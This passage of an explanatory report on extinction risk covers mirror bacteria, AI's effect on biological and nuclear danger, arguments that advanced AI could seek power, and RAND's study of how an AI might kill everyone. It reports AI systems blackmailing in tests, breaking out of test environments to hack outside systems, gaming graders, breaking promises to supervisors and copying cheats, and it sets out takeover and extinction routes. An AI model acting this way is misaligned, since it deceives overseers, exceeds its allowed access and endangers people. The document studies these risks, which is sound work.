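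But an attacker would also have to reach distant and isolated people, and most would have reasons not to try. A government that released an uncontrollable disease would be attacking its own population too. The groups that have wanted mass death have been small and not very capable. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent years trying to make biological weapons and failed. Countries can also protect themselves. New Zealand eliminated local spread of COVID-19 in 2020 by closing its borders and locking down early. However, an isolated country would have to keep a worse disease out for longer, and an attacker might try more than once.

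### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are the most serious biological exception to the argument that somebody would escape. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, and scientists would have to build it. Ordinary life could not evolve into one, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

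In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it either. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants while spreading through soil and water.

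This would overcome both protections that limit other diseases. The bacteria could live outside humans, so they would not die out as people became scarce, and they could keep reaching remote places for decades. They could also destroy the crops that survivors depended on.

Several of the scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to make mirror cells. One of them, John Glass, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that many in the group had at first expected mirror bacteria to starve outside a laboratory, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness. They changed their minds after finding that there were enough nutrients with no handedness. Glass added that nobody in the group had thought of a countermeasure good enough to protect the biosphere.

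WHO is slightly more hopeful about protecting people. A few existing antibiotics might work, and researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but making enough in time would be very hard. Protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible.

Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would do well in the wild. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that the bacteria would be at a severe competitive disadvantage, and compared the warning to banning the transistor out of fear of cybercrime decades later. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about the threat and thought important evidence was missing. They did not know whether mirror bacteria could compete for food, whether natural predators would eat them, or how quickly immune systems would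 respond.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The claim that these bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Some of the sugar structures that immune systems use to distinguish harmless cells from threats already vary in handedness between species. Researchers could test parts of the claim without building a mirror organism, by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers that the most important next step.

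Official bodies have mostly taken the warning seriously. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in *Mirror Life* that mirror life could be a catastrophic threat to humanity in some scenarios. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several US funders have refused to fund attempts to create mirror life. In 2019, by contrast, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells.

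These steps are mostly voluntary. In early 2026, Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium, although the scientists behind the warning believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Researchers disagree about how much related work to stop. Some would forbid mirror ribosomes, the mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, because they would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Others want to use them to manufacture medicines. Work on detection has also begun. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a test based on light.

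Building a mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years, so the danger falls almost entirely after 2036 unless progress speeds up sharply. Mirror bacteria would account for a large part of the hundred-year risk if the warning is right, but almost none of it if Ellington is right.

### Does AI change these risks?

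AI could raise or lower all of these risks, even if people stay in charge of it. The clearest concern is that it could give more people the skills to make a biological weapon. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

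The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3% at a constant 0.3% a year, and about 14% at 1.5% a year. The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median yearly estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies restricted dangerous help and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen orders.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than COVID-19, and it would have to kill about 82,000 times as many people to cause extinction. The study is good evidence that the experts expected AI to make deliberate or accidental outbreaks more common, but it is weak evidence about extinction, which depends on the worst outbreaks and on whether any isolated groups survive them.

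The main concern about AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could leave leaders less time to think or give them false confidence. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A commander who had learned to trust a usually reliable AI system might not have doubted the warning. AI could also make war more likely by helping one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would have more reason to fire them first.

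Language models can also give reckless advice. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five models run countries in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a simulation with no real consequences is a poor guide to what a government would do. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But under that agreement, a president could still decide to use them because of a faulty AI warning.

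AI could also make people safer. It can speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, look for unfamiliar germs in sewage, and help governments check whether a missile warning is plausible. Other stages of vaccine and drug development often take longer than design, though. Researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. AI will save many more lives in a pandemic if it also shortens those stages.

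Attackers have the advantage in an ordinary epidemic, because they need to succeed only once while defenders must stop every attempt, but defenders largely have the advantage in preventing extinction. To cause extinction, an attacker has to reach nearly everyone, while defenders need only keep a few thousand people safe somewhere. Better air filters, protective equipment and food stores could therefore reduce the extinction risk a good deal, even if they did little to prevent a global catastrophe. Mirror bacteria might be the exception, since a protected community would still need to find safe food for many years.

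It may become hard to separate AI risk from the other risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophe risk to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Some experts argued that AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a disease, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, so adding the two estimates could count the same deaths twice.

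### Which is the most dangerous?

The order of the causes depends on the outcome and the deadline. In the table, 1 marks the most likely cause, and engineered diseases include mirror bacteria.

| Hazard | Global catastrophe by 2036 | Extinction by 2036 | Global catastrophe by 2126 | Extinction by 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 | Joint 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Engineered disease | Joint 2 | Joint 1 | 2 | 1 |
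| Natural pandemic | Joint 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Climate change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Nuclear war ranks first for catastrophe because the weapons already exist and a war could begin at any time. Engineered disease ranks above it for extinction over a hundred years, mainly because biotechnology will keep improving and because a self-sustaining organism could reach survivors in places that soot and fallout would spare. Climate change ranks above natural pandemics for extinction by 2126 because it could set off or worsen the other dangers, though this is the least certain position in the table.

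The difference in likelihood between catastrophe and extinction is much larger than the differences between hazards. In the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, which Hadshar lists, nuclear catastrophe is about 50 times as likely as nuclear extinction. The ratio is about 80 for engineered diseases and over 500 for natural ones.

Forecasters disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered disease is the greater risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction. Ord thinks engineered disease is over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His figures cover all existential catastrophes, not just extinction, and run to 2120, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The superforecasters also gave their answers in 2022, two years before the warning about mirror bacteria.

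These rankings all assume that nobody is hunting the survivors. A hostile AI might hunt them, and researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, have studied whether an AI like that could use the same weapons to kill everyone.

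## Why might an advanced AI act against humanity?

The usual argument that an AI could turn on people starts with training, where developers have much more control over how a system behaves than over the goals it learns. If those goals differ from the ones the developers intended, the system may be able to pursue them better with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch it off. People would try to stop it, but a system much more capable than they are could win.

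### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour as a list of instructions. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it on a huge set of examples. After each batch, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's score. This is how a language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automated grader scores the results, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

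Different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for high scores will both give helpful answers in training, as long as those answers score well. They will act differently only when helping users no longer earns the best score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two simple cases from earlier research. Researchers rewarded an AI player for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both seemed to have learned the intended task until conditions changed.

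In this argument, a "goal" is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, even though it has no feelings about winning or losing.

### Why power helps with most goals

An AI system trying to cure a disease would do better with more computers and money, and would fail if someone switched it off halfway. The same is true of a system trying to run a company or prove a theorem. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether this holds depends on the system's goal and the limits it operates under.

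Shutdown is a particular worry because it leaves a system with fewer possible outcomes. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and bring about any of 99 others. If it ranked the 100 outcomes at random, it would rank shutdown first only 1% of the time. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep many options open.

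David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that results like these fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Power can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort and risk of seizing it. For example, hardly any baker would try to take over a town, even though doing so could help them sell more bread.

Developers also do not pick goals at random. They can train a system to accept shutdown, which makes shutdown much more likely to come first than the count suggests. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object to counting arguments in general, because the number of ways something could happen is a poor guide to what training will produce. They point out that far more possible networks memorise their training examples than learn the underlying pattern, yet trained networks usually learn the pattern.

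These objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any capable AI would seek power, but they do less damage to the narrower claim that systems with ambitious, long-term goals would. A system that has to expand a business for ten years might have far more use for a power station than one that answers a single question and stops. Companies have reason to build systems with long-term goals, since customers will pay for an AI that can manage a long project alone.

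### Why people might lose

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) attributes humanity's control over its environment largely to mental abilities such as planning, learning and cooperating. He sees no reason to think human brains are near the limit of what is possible. A computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers also aren't limited to the size of a skull, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

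Some writers compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People will also control many parts of the process that produces advanced AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

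He is more worried about active opposition. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, a power-seeking AI would try to stop people from correcting the problem. Its copies might also coordinate with one another much better than groups of humans can.

### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect every human to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

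Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about goals with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and humans ended up with a taste for sweetness. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to depend on its training in similarly unpredictable ways. The mismatch would become obvious only when the system was powerful enough to create things that did not exist in training.

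They also think that very few of the goals the system might end up with would be best served by a world full of thriving people. People would use land and energy that the system could use for something else, and they might build a rival superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot make advanced AI safe in the usual way, by learning from failures. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. They also think people can expect to lose to such a system without knowing how, just as a beginner can safely predict losing to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves.

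One objection to the evolution analogy is that developers can test a model thousands of times, look for warning signs inside the network and retrain it. Natural selection had no intentions and no way to inspect humans partway through and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers understand far too little of what they see inside a network to rely on this.

Not everyone who expects superintelligence soon thinks it would escape control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters also expect very rapid progress but think the first country or company to build superintelligence would control it and could use it to dominate everyone else.

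### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities together.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
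| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
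| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The systems in premise 1 only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy, so they need not be superintelligent. Premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones, because even if safe systems are possible, companies may end up using unsafe ones that are cheaper or more capable and seem well behaved. Carlsmith regards the damage in premise 4, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, as very far from the total loss of power in premise 5.

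Carlsmith's result is not a probability of extinction, because he thinks an AI could disempower people through mass killing but could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had considered the original figure imprecise, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which could have influenced him in ways hard to correct for.

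The first two premises look much closer to certain than they did in 2021, since AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and companies compete hard to sell them. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four numbers would give about 10%.

### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has criticised arguments of this form for what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the combined probability. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%, even though someone who chose 90% may have just meant "almost certainly".

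People may also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If companies were already selling AI systems that would seek power, later failures might look much more likely than they do today. If Carlsmith had given premises 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 60%, 80% and 60%, the overall probability would have been about 14%, nearly three times his figure.

The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a different complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Lifland thinks it would be better to ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares has raised a similar concern. If safety depends on four things, each with an 80% chance of going well if the earlier ones have, the chance that they all go well is only 41%. A commenter on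 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued more simply that an estimate of 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which is a lot of confidence.

Carlsmith accepts some of this. He calls his figure a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for that. But he points out that an argument with few steps can hide how many things need to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this was a weak check because he already had the original numbers in mind.

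Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier premises are true. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the numbers, particularly those for premises 3 to 5. Carlsmith had little evidence on these premises from real AI systems in 2021, but researchers now have some.

### Do AI systems learn tolerable values?

Many people doubt premise 3 because of how language models learn. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot about right and wrong, and then on feedback about its behaviour. The resulting values may be imperfect but are unlikely to be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

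Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests, researchers put Claude and other models in fictional workplaces where they could do harm, and some used blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced Claude's behaviour mainly to online writing that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself.

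In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that gave them fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. But training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the models' test scores without improving their behaviour in separate audits.

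This counts against premise 3, because a fairly simple change to training improved behaviour in situations it did not directly cover. But it is far from showing that the same methods would work on a system capable of taking over. The failed version also shows that a model can improve on a test without improving more generally.

Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found evidence to the contrary. They tested whether reinforcement learning had taught OpenAI's o3 model to please its grader rather than its users or developers. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so they changed what the model believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of o3 from one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on large sets of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the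 task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
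|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. A second experiment tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, and over an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so the later versions had probably not just become better at absorbing documents.

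The researchers also tested two open models that another group had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results support premise 3 more directly than the blackmail tests do. They suggest that ordinary training can produce an unintended goal, and that a model with that goal could pass a safety test because it predicts that good behaviour will score well. Further safety training might then teach it more about what graders reward without changing the goal. This makes it hard to tell from good test results alone whether a remedy like Kutasov's has changed a model's values.

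But the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The versions of o3 also hadn't received the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. Most importantly, pursuing a good grade is not the same as trying to gain power over people. A model that pursues good grades could become dangerous if taking control of the grading process became the easiest way to score well, but o3 did nothing like that in these tests.

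### AI systems that broke the rules in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest public model, and the other was more capable and unreleased. OpenAI was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated environment, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models tried to obtain the answer instead of solving the challenge as intended. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

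The incident is a small, real example of instrumental behaviour. The models hacked Hugging Face to do well on a test, and no one has shown that they had any goal that involved harming it.

Anthropic's models have done similar things. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

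Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in hacking tests where Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to place malicious software in a public code library, while repeatedly stating that it thought it was in a simulation. That mistaken belief does not fully explain its behavior. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

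Neither 9 in 43 nor 4 in 481 million is a good estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in normal use. The first comes from a test that required hacking, and in most of the records behind the second, the model had no chance to reach the internet.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported other incidents, including cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and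 were much less serious than the earlier hacking.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These incidents are mainly relevant to premises 3 and 4. They show that companies build and use systems that sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for, even after extensive safety work. But the known damage is tiny compared with $1 trillion, and most of the systems seem to have been trying to finish an assigned task. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Extinction would require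 a system to pursue an aim that conflicted with human survival, keep pursuing it against resistance, and have a way to kill everyone.

A few behaviours that researchers now study are closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes cases where a model disobeys a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI for years, says in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) that fears about human extinction do not concern current systems.

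### Would people notice the problem in time?

A common reason for optimism is that AI systems will fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and that people will respond. This is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for giving premise 4 a 35% chance of being false. He expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents, and governments have largely avoided human cloning even though it might be possible.

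Geo News reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic restricted some internet access during testing after its October findings. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told Geo News that the situation was still controllable, though he wanted governments to regulate AI.

Competition makes it harder to respond strongly. If a safer system costs more or does less, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. In 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to Geo News, the company argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Progress could also be so fast that people have little time to learn from one failure before the next, especially if AI systems do much of the research.

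A system might also hide its faults. To do this, it would need to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this ability as a precondition for the power-seeking argument. A system with this ability and long-term goals could behave well for years, until it was strong enough to stop. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but doubts that it would be common or easy, because it requires a particular set of incentives and people will be looking for it.

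Tests can miss problems even when no system is hiding anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

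In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a checker had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those rejected cheats still cheated.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, the overall share of agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

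This is relevant to premise 5, which concerns the combined effect of many systems. A company that tested agents one at a time would have seen a low rate of cheating and could have been badly surprised when it used hundreds together. If harmful behaviour spreads between agents, failures may also happen in many places at once, which would make them harder to contain.

However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Cheating also did not always last, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, though other researchers have found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than a rival from OpenAI. Copying a teammate's shortcut is also very different from joining a conspiracy, and none of the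 agents was trying to take anything from people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thinks it might be the last. It could be the last if the next generation of models were much better at avoiding detection, or if developers fixed the visible behaviour without understanding its cause. Abbass's view is more plausible if progress is slow enough for companies to investigate each failure before they build much more capable models.

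If people failed to correct a power-seeking AI in time, they could lose control permanently. To end humanity, the AI would still need a physical way to kill billions of people and find the survivors.

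## Could an AI physically kill everyone?

In May 2025, three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction. They hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. Vermeer explains their reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he writes that humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out.

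### The routes RAND examined

The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They considered an AI that a government had built into its nuclear command, one that tricked leaders into launching, and one that took control of the weapons without permission. In each case, the weapons would not be destructive enough. Firing all 12,000 or so warheads would not hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This fits the famine simulations, in which about a billion people survive the largest war.

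RAND's researchers were less sure about disease. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or judge whether it was likely.

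The third route was deliberately heating the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it could not see clearly how AI would help bring it about.

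Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed that someone was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. An AI would have to hide the production of over 10,000 times as much. The planet would also take years to heat up, so people would have time to look for the factories and shut them down.

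Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. That may be slightly too reassuring, because the team mostly judged each method separately. According to The Sociable, the researchers accepted that a capable attacker might combine methods. A disease would not have to be quite as deadly if the attacker could use other weapons against the survivors.

### What the AI would need

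RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice the plan
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintained it had died

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

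The need for an extinction objective is the most doubtful item on the list. It makes sense for the three routes RAND studied, since making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas would have to be deliberate. But people have driven many species extinct by clearing their habitat, without wanting them dead. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament suggested that AI could also cause extinction without aiming for it. According to Hadshar, they imagined an AI that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold, one that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, and rival AI systems that killed everyone while fighting one another. An AI would need enormous industrial power to do any of this, so it would already have largely taken over.

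### Winning control first

Critics of the study replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. In May 1940 the German air force bombed Rotterdam and killed roughly 1,000 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Dutch army surrendered within a day because its commanders saw no point in fighting. An AI might also gain control by doing relatively little damage and showing that it could do much more. It could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone, and could order some people to make the weapons or trick them into it.

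This is a strong objection to RAND's method. Two of the biggest obstacles in the study, the need for secrecy and the difficulty of reaching communities that isolate themselves, matter much less if nobody can resist. Extinction could also come long after a takeover. Suppose an AI took control in 2034 and then had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone remaining. The chance of extinction would be about 2% by 2036 and about 60% by 2126.

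The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, though, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and most of them expected to live. People who thought they were facing extermination would have far less reason to give up. Controlling governments also doesn't mean controlling every mountain valley, as many occupying armies have discovered. The objection doesn't explain how an AI would win control, which would require much of the physical reach and skill at deception that RAND listed.

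### People who are hard to reach

Forecasters in the tournament gave detailed reasons for doubting that an AI could kill every last person, or would try to. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. It also estimated that uncontacted tribes have about 10,000 members, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction.

Several teams thought the effort required would deter an AI from killing everyone. It would have to search every small island and jungle village, where people would have little that it wanted and no means of switching it off. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because raccoons are hardly a threat.

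Attempts to exterminate other animals suggest that killing every human could take great effort. Conservationists declared the island of South Georgia free of rats in 2018, after a campaign that took most of a decade. Rats still thrive in nearly every large city, although people are far more intelligent than rats and have wanted to get rid of them for centuries. Humans are easier to find than rats and reproduce much more slowly, but they can work out what is happening and hide.

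Whether hunting down survivors would take too much effort depends on the AI's resources. Searching every inhabited island would be a huge task for an AI with a few thousand robots but a trivial one for an AI with billions. Remote communities are therefore good protection against an AI that has only just won, but much poorer protection against one that has spent decades building.

People would also fight back. One team argued that an AI would need time to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories, and that the armed forces of the United States, China, Russia and other countries would meanwhile try to stop it. Others expected AI to strengthen defences as well as attacks. The more worried forecasters answered that an AI might only need to succeed once, and that it could invent weapons nobody has thought of.

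### Methods nobody has thought of

Stuart Russell makes the same point by comparing people to chimpanzees. He told the news agency AFP, in a story that Geo News republished, that if you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, they probably could not give all the right answers. People trying to list a superintelligence's methods would be in a similar position.

A list of ways to destroy a city written in 1900 would have left out the nuclear bomb, because nobody had discovered the physics behind it. So RAND's finding that three known ways to kill everyone are very hard cannot show that every way is.

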